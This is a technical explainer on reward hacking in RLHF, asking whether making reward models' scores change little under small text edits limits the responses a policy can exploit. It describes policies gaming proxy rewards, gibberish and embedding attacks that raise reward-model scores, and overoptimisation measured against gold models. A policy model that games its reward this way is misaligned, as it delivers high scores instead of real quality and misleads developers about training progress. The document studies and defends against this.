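# Input smoothness of reward models and its effect on exploitable responses

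## Reward models and the responses that exploit them

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y), which should track how good the response is. Developers of language models and image generators use reward models because people cannot grade all the outputs a training run produces. The developers collect judgements of a limited sample from people or from another AI model, and fit the reward model to those judgements. Then they train a second model, the policy, to produce responses that score high. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

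The score is a proxy for the true reward r*(x, y), the quality that developers want but nobody observes directly. Training optimizes the score, so where the two differ, a policy can keep gaining score while its responses stop improving or get worse. This is called reward hacking. Researchers have tried larger reward models, averages over many reward models, and fresh rounds of feedback. Another remedy is input smoothness, which means that the score changes only a little when the response changes a little. Developers hope this leaves fewer undeserved high scores for the policy to find.

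### Learning a score from pairs

Training data for a reward model usually come as pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give it in the standard form:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

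The margin is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the preferred response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the margin is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. At a margin of 3 the loss is only 0.05, so a larger margin can reduce it only slightly.

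The formula contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the absolute level of a reward model's output is meaningless. The loss is also computed only on responses in the data set. For any other response, the score is the network's extrapolation, and the policy will produce such responses throughout its training.

### Optimising against the score

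In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the policy π so as to raise its average score, minus a charge for moving away from the starting policy π₀:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), in units called nats. The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty. In the exact solution to this problem, π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If one response outscores another by β, its odds against the other are therefore about 2.7 times higher than under π₀. Wolf and colleagues used β = 0.0001, which is so small that, at the exact optimum, a score advantage of 0.001 would multiply the odds by about 22,000. In a run like that, the length of training presumably limits how far the policy moves from π₀ more than the penalty does.

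Best-of-n selection does not train the policy. The developer draws n responses from π₀, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The conventional formula for its KL divergence from π₀ is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 8.0 nats for n = 8,192. These figures are not directly comparable with those from reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL than best-of-n does, both to improve it and to overoptimize it.

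### What makes a response exploitable

Comparing r with r* requires a common scale, since the level of each is arbitrary. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the starting policy's average was zero, and scaled the true-reward stand-in to unit variance. With some such convention in place, the exploitable responses to a prompt x are those whose score exceeds their true reward by at least a chosen amount δ:

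E(x, δ) = { y : r(x, y) − r*(x, y) ≥ δ }

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity with the opposite sign, r* − r, and calls it the proxy gap. A good response is also exploitable if it scores higher than it deserves, though choosing it may do no harm. Harm occurs when an overrated response is chosen over a better one. Underrating a response is also an error, but optimisation moves the policy away from underrated responses, so some good answers never appear.

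One measure of this set's size is the number of responses in it. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, and any imperfect reward model probably overrates an enormous number of them. That number matters little for training if the policy never finds those responses. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed that overrated responses can exist but be hard to find by chance: a top-ranked reward model gave low scores to random gibberish, but a trained search found gibberish that the model scored above good answers.

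The important quantities in training are the probability that a policy puts on exploitable responses and how easily optimisation can raise it. If exploitable responses make up 0.1% of what the starting policy generates and outscore everything else, best-of-n picks one whenever the sample contains one, which happens 1.6% of the time at n = 16, 63% at n = 1,000 and 99.97% at n = 8,192. Similarly, if they outscore the rest by 7β, their share rises from 0.1% to 52% at the KL-penalised optimum.

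*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes this as amplification, in which an error that is rare under the base model becomes common under the optimised one. The optimiser needs no representation of the scorer's weakness, because keeping the high-scoring responses is enough to cause this. The effect also occurs outside text. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns models that turn images and instructions into actions, the top-scoring candidate was overestimated more often as n grew.

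By the same arithmetic, a partial remedy can look good under light optimisation but barely help under heavy optimisation. Suppose a smoother reward model halved the exploitable probability in the example, leaving 0.05%. The chance of picking an exploit would fall from 63% to 39% at n = 1,000, but it would still be 98% at n = 8,192. Researchers testing a remedy therefore need to report how much optimisation they applied.

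### Reward hacking measured with a gold model

Measuring r − r* requires some access to r*, and human labels are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem with a synthetic set-up that later work has copied. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human annotators and labels pairs of responses. Smaller proxy reward models learn from those labels, and a policy then optimises a proxy while the experimenters track its gold score. The gold model is generally much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that real human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture, and that the difference in size imitates this.

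In the 2022 experiments the gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, of which the experimenters held back a tenth for testing. As optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and later fell. For best-of-n, with d as the square root of the KL distance, it followed the curve

gold score = d · (a − b · d)

which peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at the starting level by d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, where it held, so the curve is more than a fit after the fact. More preference data improved the gold scores, and larger proxies brought a smaller b. The KL penalty brought no measurable gain in gold score at a given distance and acted like stopping early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

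Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in gold score mainly to the policy drifting away from the responses on which the proxy was trained. For instance, if longer answers tended to be better in the training data, the policy could drift towards ever longer answers. Independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy would not explain the fall, because the gold score would still rise, only more slowly than the proxy predicted. Gao and colleagues interpreted the smaller b of larger proxies as a gain in robustness, but b is a fitted coefficient, and they did not measure how the proxies' scores changed when the inputs changed.

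*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a family of selection methods that includes best-of-n, true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. True reward can therefore improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The rise followed by a fall is the familiar pattern, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it again for standard best-of-n.

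Later gold-model studies have tested how far more data can reduce overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters and a policy of 410 million, and ran four rounds of labelling, reward-model training and policy training. In the first round, the gold score turned negative beyond a distance of about 200 nats. By the fourth, with new labels on the policy's latest outputs, the score stayed positive even at large distances, but some overoptimisation remained in every variant they tried.

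Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran the largest of these experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 test prompts. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score that selection could reach. This score grew roughly with the square root of log M. If that trend continued, repeating the gain from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A plain logarithm fits the smallest proxy almost as well (it explains 99.0% of the variance against 99.2%) and would put the figure at 150 million. Under either fit, adding data alone raises the score slowly, which gives some reason to look at the shape of the reward model itself.

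All these results rely on a gold model, which is itself a reward model, and Gao and colleagues cautioned that reward models may make similar errors. A response that both the proxy and the gold model overrate therefore counts as a success. The set-up also does not capture any difference between what labellers choose and what people want.

### Adversarial examples and the smoothness hypothesis

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. The best-known examples are photographs whose pixels have been changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make an image classifier give the wrong label. Text does not allow arbitrarily small changes, so attackers swap characters, words or tokens, often using the model's gradient to choose the swap. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out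 that success is easy to check when the target is a scorer, since an attack on a reward model works if the edited version of a rejected response outscores the chosen one. In terms of r and r*, the attacker starts from a response y and finds a nearby y′ with a much higher score but no higher true reward. If the score of y was fair, y′ is exploitable.

Tamber and colleagues describe the policy in RLHF as an adaptive adversary of the reward model. The comparison doesn't require hostile intent, because each training update makes high-scoring responses more likely, much as an attacker would search for them. Unlike an attacker's search, training stores the result in the policy's weights, where it can carry over to other prompts. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) traces the proposal to search deliberately for responses on which the reward model and annotators disagree to 2016, and Gao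 and colleagues called adversarial robustness a closely related field. By 2023, safety researchers had extended the argument to any plan in which one model supervises another. The supervising model is most exposed when its output is the training signal, because training then directly rewards exploiting it. A model used only as a final check faces much weaker pressure.

This leads to the hypothesis that many reward-hacking outputs are adversarial examples of the reward model, and that a smoother reward model has fewer of them. A reward model is smoother if small changes to a response move its score less, relative to the overall spread of scores. The hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that a good share of reward-hacking outputs lie close to responses that the reward model scores correctly. The second is that flattening the score around those responses lowers undeserved scores without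 also erasing deserved differences in score. Either claim could be false even if the other is true, and some researchers dispute that reward models need this kind of robustness at all.

*Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, calls for reward models that resist exploitation and for contests in which one team builds a flawed reward model and another tries to detect the flaw. It does not list input smoothness as a subproblem, but it does distinguish errors in the human labels from errors in how the reward model generalises from them. Smoothness can affect only the generalisation errors. If a misleading answer fooled the annotators, a smooth reward model that fits their labels will give high scores to that answer and to similar answers.

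## What input smoothness means for a model that scores text

To test the smoothness hypothesis, researchers have to state how far a score may move when a response changes by a given amount. The usual tool is the Lipschitz constant, L. For a fixed prompt x, it is the largest ratio of score change to distance over all pairs of different responses:

L(x) = max |r(x, y) − r(x, y′)| / d(y, y′)

If L = 3, two responses that lie 0.5 apart can differ in score by at most 1.5. This constant is global: it covers every pair of strings, including gibberish, so a single odd pair can set its value. The local constant at a response y uses only the texts y′ within a chosen distance ρ of it:

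L(x, y, ρ) = max |r(x, y) − r(x, y′)| / d(y, y′), for 0 < d(y, y′) ≤ ρ

The local constant never exceeds the global one. It is more useful while a policy produces fluent answers, because steepness among random strings does no harm until the policy starts producing them. Nobody can check every neighbour of a long response, so researchers estimate both constants.

### Three distances between texts

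Both definitions contain a distance d. An image is a fixed-length list of pixel values, so Euclidean distance applies. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) explains that the Lipschitz methods developed for images do not carry over directly to text, because text varies in length and consists of discrete characters. Two reviews, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), recommend the Levenshtein distance instead. This is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. It satisfies the axioms of a metric, so a Lipschitz constant based on it is well defined. Counting tokens instead of characters works the same way.

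When distance is counted in edits, the global L is the largest score change that one edit can cause anywhere, because any text can be turned into any other through a chain of single edits. If no single edit moves the score by more than 3, ten edits cannot move it by more than 30. Keeping L small is a strict requirement. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained small convolutional text classifiers with L at most 1 per character edit. On AG-News, a data set of news articles labeled by topic, they could guarantee a correct prediction under any one-character change for 38.8% of the texts, and under any two changes for 13.9%. Reward models are far larger than these classifiers and have a different architecture.

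A second option is the Euclidean distance between token embeddings, the vectors a language model converts its input into. These vectors can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so gradients can guide the search for harmful changes. In one training method, Tamber and colleagues drew a random perturbation inside a ball of radius ε around the embeddings, then took one gradient step in the direction that increased the reward model's loss, staying inside the ball.

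Almost every point in such a ball corresponds to no text, so a policy could never produce it. If Euclidean distance is measured over the whole response, replacing one embedding in a 400-token response with another at distance D counts the same as moving all 400 by D/20. Euclidean distance also can't handle insertions, because it compares only sequences of equal length. The ERP distance, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues used between the layers of their classifiers, handles them by counting each inserted vector as a change equal to its norm.

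The third option replaces gradual distance with sets of paraphrases. For each response, the researcher collects a set of paraphrases and requires the model to give them all similar scores. This amounts to setting the distance between two responses to 1 if they are in the same set and infinity otherwise, so L becomes the largest score gap within any set. *reWordBench* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of rewritten inputs for reward models, and Tamber and colleagues both trained reward models to score paraphrases similarly.

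The weak point is the set of rewordings, which may not all preserve meaning. A chain of rewordings, each close to the last, can drift from the original meaning, so membership in the set does not define a true metric. Machine-learning models generated the paraphrases in *reWordBench* with no strict guarantee of equivalence, although the paraphrases looked reasonable in small manual checks. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which reused the benchmark's 28 transformations, notes that the ones that imitate natural noise may not fully preserve meaning.

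Four edits show how much the distances differ. The figures in the last two rows assume an answer of about 200 words with 40 punctuation marks.

| Change to the response | Character edits | Token embeddings | Paraphrase set | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting "not" into the main claim | 4 | One inserted vector | Outside | Changes a lot |
| Changing one digit in a proof | 1 | One replaced vector | Outside | Can change a lot |
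| Removing all punctuation | 40 | 40 or so removed vectors | Usually inside | Changes little |
| Full rewording, same content | Several hundred | Most vectors differ | Inside | Changes little |

The number of edits between two texts is often small when their meanings differ and large when they mean the same thing. If L, the most the score can change per edit, is low, the model scores less accurately because it can't respond enough when a single word or digit matters. The same L lets a rewording of 600 edits change the score by up to 600L, which is hardly a restriction. Embedding distance has the same problem, because the vector for "not" has the same length whether the word reverses a sentence's meaning or hardly affects it.

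Paraphrase sets classify all four cases correctly if their builders judge each case correctly. The builders have to check even punctuation changes, since deleting one character turns 1.5 into 15. Paraphrase sets also don't limit how much the score can change when an edit produces text outside the set, so a reward model could score all paraphrases alike and still give extra credit for an irrelevant closing sentence.

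A distance in meaning would suit the purpose better. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring it in the hidden space of the language model being trained, but concede that a distance is "difficult to define for LMs". A learned distance also has errors. If the network fails to distinguish two texts with different meanings, it will place them close together, and a reward model built on the same network may fail to distinguish them too.

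### Smooth scores and stable rankings

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a natural question is how far a response must change before the order can flip. Suppose the preferred response y₁ outscores the rejected response y₂ by the margin m, and an edit of size d turns y₂ into y₂′. By the definition of L,

r(x, y₂′) ≤ r(x, y₂) + L · d

so the order cannot flip until L · d reaches m, that is, until d reaches m/L. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the margin is 1.5, and with L = 3 the flip distance is 0.5. If both responses change by up to d, the preferred one can fall by L · d while the rejected one rises by as much. The margin then shrinks by up to 2L · d, and the flip distance is m/(2L), or 0.25.

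Abad Rocamora and colleagues derive a similar guarantee for classifiers. They divide the gap between two class scores by the Lipschitz constant of that gap and round down to whole edits. A flip distance of 0.5 may be useful in embedding space, but it offers no protection when distance is counted in edits, because a single edit could already raise the rejected response's score from 0.5 to 3.5. At L = 0.5 per edit, two edits would be safe and a third could produce a tie.

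The flip distance is a worst-case guarantee, and real edits rarely raise the score at the maximum rate. A local constant often gives a longer guaranteed distance, provided it holds over that whole distance.

The smoothness of a reward model's scores does not determine whether its rankings are stable. Suppose a model takes 2 points off any response without punctuation. Its scores are not smooth, but if both responses in a pair lose their punctuation, their order stays the same. Another model might have a Lipschitz constant of only L = 0.3 but score a good answer just 0.03 above a bad one. A change of slightly more than 0.1 in the bad answer can then reverse their order.

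Training methods differ in which of the two properties they target. The embedding method of Tamber and colleagues perturbs the tokens of the prompt and both responses, and minimises the resulting preference loss. This trains the reward model to keep the two responses in the same order under perturbation, which it can do by widening the margin between their scores without reducing L. Tamber and colleagues' paraphrase method directly penalises the squared difference between the scores of a response and its rewording.

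Reinforcement learning responds to the size of score differences as well as their order. At the KL-penalised optimum, an edit that raises a mediocre answer's score by an undeserved 2β, where β is the KL penalty coefficient, makes that answer about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. The answer may still rank below a better one, so checking only that rankings are stable would not reveal the change.

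### Robustness against increases only

A Lipschitz bound limits increases and decreases in score equally, but a policy gains only from increases. A one-sided requirement could instead prevent small edits from raising the score without merit, while still letting it drop sharply when adding "not" reverses a correct answer.

Tamber and colleagues use a penalty of this kind for character and word edits, for token swaps chosen by gradient, and for inserted sentences. For a response y and its corrupted copy y′, the penalty is

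max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

If the original scores 1.0 and the copy scores 0.2, the penalty is zero, but if the copy scores 1.8, the penalty is 0.64. The squared difference used for paraphrases would give a penalty of 0.64 in both cases, which makes sense for paraphrases because a fair one should neither raise nor lower the score.

The one-sided version works only if the researcher knows which text is the original and which is the corrupted copy. A rise in score from y to y′ is a fall from y′ to y, so banning rises in both directions between all neighbouring pairs would ban every change in score. The one-sided version also assumes that corruption doesn't improve an answer. This is usually true of random corruption, but the edits include word deletions, and deleting "not" from a false sentence can make it true. The penalty then discourages a deserved rise.

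Undeserved falls in score can also affect training indirectly. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms sample a group of responses to each prompt and train on each response's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. If the reward model wrongly gives one good response a very low score, the average drops and every other response's advantage rises. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a large error on one response can flip the signs of the others' advantages this way. One-sided robustness therefore guards against the main cause of exploitation but not all causes.

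### The scale of the scores

L is only meaningful relative to the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both L and every margin by ten, so rankings and flip distances stay the same. The policy's training may not change either. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which cancels the factor of ten.

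Researchers should state smoothness relative to the spread of scores, for instance as the Lipschitz constant L divided by the standard deviation of scores on the starting policy's responses. Suppose one reward model has L = 3 and a spread of 1.5, and another has L = 0.6 and a spread of 0.2. The first model's score can change by up to 2 spreads per unit of distance and the second's by up to 3, so the second is rougher even though its L is one fifth as large. The spread should come from responses to the same prompt, because score differences between prompts can be arbitrary.

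A reward model can reduce a training penalty on raw L by shrinking all its scores. The preference loss limits this to some extent. For example, reducing a margin from 3 to 0.3 raises the loss on that pair from 0.05 to 0.55. But if the penalty is strong enough, part of the apparent gain in smoothness may be shrinkage.

Shrinking the scores can also distort a comparison between policies. Ono and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues both used Dr.GRPO, a GRPO variant that omits the division by the standard deviation. With such an algorithm and a fixed β, dividing all scores by ten has the same effect on the optimum as making the KL penalty ten times stronger. A policy trained on the shrunken scores would stay closer to its starting point and might show less reward hacking, even though the reward model was no smoother in relative terms.

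### Smoothed labels, hidden states and token scores

Several other remedies for reward hacking have names such as smoothing, flatness or robustness. They differ from input smoothness in what they keep stable, so evidence that one works may not apply to another.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) smooths the preference labels used to train a reward model. In its example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. That single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third option. If it does, minimising the usual loss pushes the third option's score above the first's without limit. The method gradually replaces hard labels, such as "A beats B", with probabilities that the reward model predicts, so that a rare comparison cannot dominate. This can prevent extreme scores, but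 the method uses no measure of distance between options, so it does not require similar responses to get similar scores.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked at the hidden state h, the vector that the network computes from the prompt and response just before the final score. A last linear layer with weights w, the head, turns this vector into the score:

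r = w · h = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

ψ is the angle between the two vectors. In their experiments, the length of w stayed near 1 throughout training, while the gap between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew and became more variable. They attribute overoptimisation to the spread in the lengths of h, and add a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch.

That penalty is zero for a batch with scores of 10 and −10, so it can affect the spread only indirectly, but Hong and colleagues measured a smaller spread of hidden-state lengths with it. In reinforcement learning with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's answers became 40% shorter and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction following, rose by 7%. The result is encouraging for the penalty but doesn't establish input smoothness. Hidden states of similar length can point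 in different directions, so two nearly identical responses could still receive very different scores.

The score can change by at most ‖w‖ per unit of distance between hidden states, and ‖w‖ is about 1 in these models. If one model is much rougher than another, the cause must therefore lie mostly in the earlier layers, where a small change in the text can move the hidden state a long way.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, smooths the score along a single response. A reward model can output a number after every token, but developers normally train and use only the last one. Nikulkov adds two penalties, one on squared differences between the numbers at successive tokens and one on differences between each number and the final score. These are meant to make each number predict the final score from the response so far. In a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B,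 the average squared difference between successive numbers fell from 9.18 to 0.06. Accuracy halfway through the responses rose from 51.1% to 84.7%, while accuracy at the end hardly changed (92.6% before, 92.5% after). Accuracy does not depend on the scale of the scores, so shrinking them cannot explain the gain.

These penalties compare the scores of partial versions of the same response, whereas input smoothness compares the final scores of different responses. In one of Nikulkov's examples, the prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response contains 10 where 8 belongs. The score drops sharply at the wrong number, as it should, and then partly recovers. A reward model with smooth scores from token to token can therefore still react strongly to one wrong token.

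### Flat optima and uncertain reward-model weights

Gradient regularisation, the method of Ackermann and colleagues, leaves the reward model unchanged and alters the policy's training. With φ for the policy's weights and J(φ) for its average score, the objective becomes

maximise J(φ) − γ · ‖∇J(φ)‖²

where ∇J(φ) is the gradient of the average score with respect to those weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training towards flat optima, where a small change in the policy's weights barely lowers the score. The researchers estimate the extra term from two gradients, one at the current weights and one a short step away. In one run, a policy of 0.5 billion parameters learned school mathematics from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge and its true reward collapsed, and regularisation prevented the collapse.

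Input smoothness enters their theory at two points. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the slope of the learned reward changes only gradually with the response, and then argue that a flat optimum in the policy's weights seldom produces two close responses with very different scores. They also assume that the true reward has a Lipschitz constant L*. Two responses within distance δ can then differ in true reward by at most L*δ, so a score gap K above that limit must be an error. If such pairs make up a share P of those that the policy produces, the reward model's preference loss exceeds the true reward's own loss by at least

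2 · (σ(K) − σ(L*δ))² · P

where σ turns a score difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. With K = 2, L*δ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the bound is 0.013, which is small next to the loss of 0.69 from guessing at random.

The proof covers policies with continuous outputs and Gaussian noise, so the evidence on language models comes from experiments. The proof also does not rule out flat regions where the score is wrong. A small gradient is weak evidence about the reward model itself, because a policy that always gave the same response would have a gradient of zero, however steeply the score changed around that response.

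SignCert-PO, the method of Ono and colleagues, deals with uncertainty about the reward model's own weights. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so they ask how far the head's weights w would have to move before the sign flipped. For response j in a group, with advantage A_j, hidden state h_j and average hidden state h̄, the answer is the radius

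Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the assumed uncertainty in w and Δ_j is the response's radius. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1.5, but their hidden states lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the average. Their radii are 0.75 and 0.15, so with ε = 0.3 their multipliers are 0.6 and −1. The policy learns to produce more of the first response and less of the second, although both received the same score. Ono and colleagues set ε as a quantile of the radii in each batch. In one set of experiments they used a quantile of 0.4, so the sign of the advantage flipped for 40% of the responses.

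Input smoothness asks for nearly the opposite. Because the score is linear in h, the advantage equals w · (h_j − h̄), and the radius becomes

Δ_j = |w · (h_j − h̄)| / ‖h_j − h̄‖ = ‖w‖ · |cos θ_j|

where θ_j is the angle between w and h_j − h̄. This is the score change per unit of distance in feature space, the very ratio that a Lipschitz constant limits. SignCert-PO gives the most trust to responses for which the ratio is large, and the largest possible value, ‖w‖, is the Lipschitz constant of the head. The reasoning behind the method is still sound. If a response is far from the average mostly in directions that w ignores, a slight change in w would bring those directions into the score.

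One of the alternative radii that Ono and colleagues derive corresponds to input smoothness. If the hidden states are uncertain and w is fixed, the radius is |A_j|/‖w‖. This has the same form as m/L, with the advantage as the margin and ‖w‖ as the Lipschitz constant.

Robustness to input noise and robustness to weight noise may still be correlated in practice. With a policy of 1 billion parameters on a summarisation task, Ono and colleagues added noise to the reward model's input embeddings and recorded how often each advantage kept its sign. This frequency had a rank correlation of 0.67 with Δ_j, close to the 0.72 they found when they added noise to all the reward model's weights. Part of this agreement probably arises because a large advantage makes a sign harder to flip under any kind of noise. The test also measures only signs, so a score could change a great deal without affecting the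 result.

SignCert-PO's results are mixed. On the same task, the gold model scored the 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries above human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% after ordinary training. With a different policy of 1.5 billion parameters, SignCert-PO reached 66.0%, ordinary training 66.9%, and a rival method 78.3%. With the KL penalty reduced to 0.001, SignCert-PO did not prevent the gold score from collapsing.

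## How smoothness is measured

Nobody can compute the Lipschitz constant L of a large reward model exactly, so it has to be estimated. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for simple network types, so no known method solves it efficiently as networks grow. An upper bound guarantees that L does not exceed some value. Finding one steep change in score gives a lower bound, but L may be much larger. An average over many edits describes typical behaviour, but it can be small even if a few edits change the score a lot.

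### Bounds from the layers

A network applies its layers one after another, so the factors by which they stretch distances multiply. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, together they stretch them by at most 6. A linear layer stretches distances by at most the norm of its weight matrix, and common activation functions do not stretch them. Multiplying the norms therefore gives an upper bound on L for fully connected and convolutional networks.

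The product of the layer norms is a valid upper bound, but it is usually far too high because it assumes that every layer amplifies a change by the maximum amount. With 32 layers of norm 1.5, the product is about 430,000. A ranking with a margin of 1.5 would then have a guaranteed flip distance of 0.0000035, which is too small to be useful. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes such global bounds as very loose for expressive networks.

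The method fails altogether for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Their self-attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights depend on dot products between vectors. Kim and colleagues prove that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. If one token is 0, all its dot products are 0, so it weights every token equally and its output is their mean. A small change to that token shifts the weights towards the larger or the smaller numbers, and the output then moves at a rate that grows without limit as the variance of the inputs increases. With all the layer's parameters equal to 1, the rate is 67 for inputs of 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for inputs of 0, 100 and −100.

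Limiting the size of the inputs makes the Lipschitz constant L finite again, but its value then depends on the limit. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, the known local bounds grow with both the length of the sequence and the size of the input vectors. A reward model processes texts of limited length and takes its token vectors from a fixed table, so its L over real texts is finite, though it could still be huge. Kim and colleagues also designed an attention layer that uses distances instead of dot products and has a provable bound for any input, but that bound can't be used to measure an existing reward model with standard attention.

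### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a usable guarantee by changing the model. Cohen and colleagues developed it for image classifiers, but it could also be applied to a pairwise ranking, which is a classification with two classes, "y₁ is better" and "y₂ is better".

1. Choose a noise level σ and add Gaussian noise to the token embeddings of both responses.
2. Score the noisy responses and record which one wins.
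3. Repeat this 100 times to guess the usual winner, say y₁.
4. Repeat it with 100,000 fresh samples and compute a lower confidence limit p for the probability that y₁ wins.
5. If p is above 0.5, certify the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose y₁ wins 90,300 of the 100,000 comparisons. The lower bound p on its probability of winning is then 0.90, at 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64, so no change to the embeddings shorter than 0.64 can reverse the majority result.

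The guarantee needs no assumption about the reward model. The ranker most vulnerable to a given shift, among all those that favour y₁ in 90% of noisy copies, has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. After a shift of length d, this ranker favours y₁ with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) − d/σ). This probability is 0.61 at d = 0.5, falls to 0.5 at the guaranteed radius of 0.64, and is 0.45 at d = 0.7. Any other ranker with the same 90% keeps favouring y₁ in most noisy copies at least up to that radius. Later work, which Cohen and colleagues cite, expresses this as a Lipschitz bound in which Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, where p is the exact winning probability. The radius is therefore a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, like the flip distance m/L.

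The certificate applies only to the majority verdict over noisy copies, so a developer who trained a policy on the original scores would have no guarantee. The certificate also covers only the order of two responses, not the size of their scores.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. Certifying one pair takes about 200,000 passes through the reward model, and even if all 100,000 samples agreed, the radius would be only 3.8σ. More noise extends the radius but obscures the input. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of images and certifiably right within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With σ = 1, accuracy was 44%, and only 12% of images had a correct prediction certified to a radius of 3. They had to train the classifiers on noisy images because a network trained only on clean ones may not classify noisy copies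 correctly. A reward model trained on ordinary text would presumably have the same difficulty with noisy embeddings. The certificate also does not cover a single-token edit if replacing the token moves its embedding further than R.

### Gradients at the token embeddings

The length of the score's gradient with respect to the token embeddings is another measure of smoothness, and it takes much less computation. For a differentiable function with a finite Lipschitz constant L, L equals the largest gradient length over all inputs. The gradient length at any one response is therefore a lower bound on L in embedding space, and the average over many responses estimates the typical slope.

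That lower bound may not apply to real texts, because the score can be steep around a response and still differ little between that response and the nearest real text. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reward Under Attack*, using process reward models, which score individual steps of reasoning. When they appended one freely chosen vector to flawed solutions of competition mathematics problems, the average score that Skywork-1.5B gave the solutions rose substantially. When they restricted the search to one real token, the average rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

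A small gradient can also be misleading. If a model turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, the slope at 0.95 is about a fifth of the slope at 0.5, only because the curve flattens near its ends. Gradients are also hard to compare between models because their embedding tables differ in scale, so a unit of distance in one is not equivalent to a unit in the other.

### Searching for the fewest edits

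An attacker can instead look for the smallest number of edits that makes a rejected response outscore the preferred one. Tamber and colleagues report edit counts for attacks on text scorers. If three edits to the rejected response close a margin of 1.5, the Lipschitz constant L is at least 0.5 per edit. This bound uses only real texts, so it avoids the main weakness of gradients.

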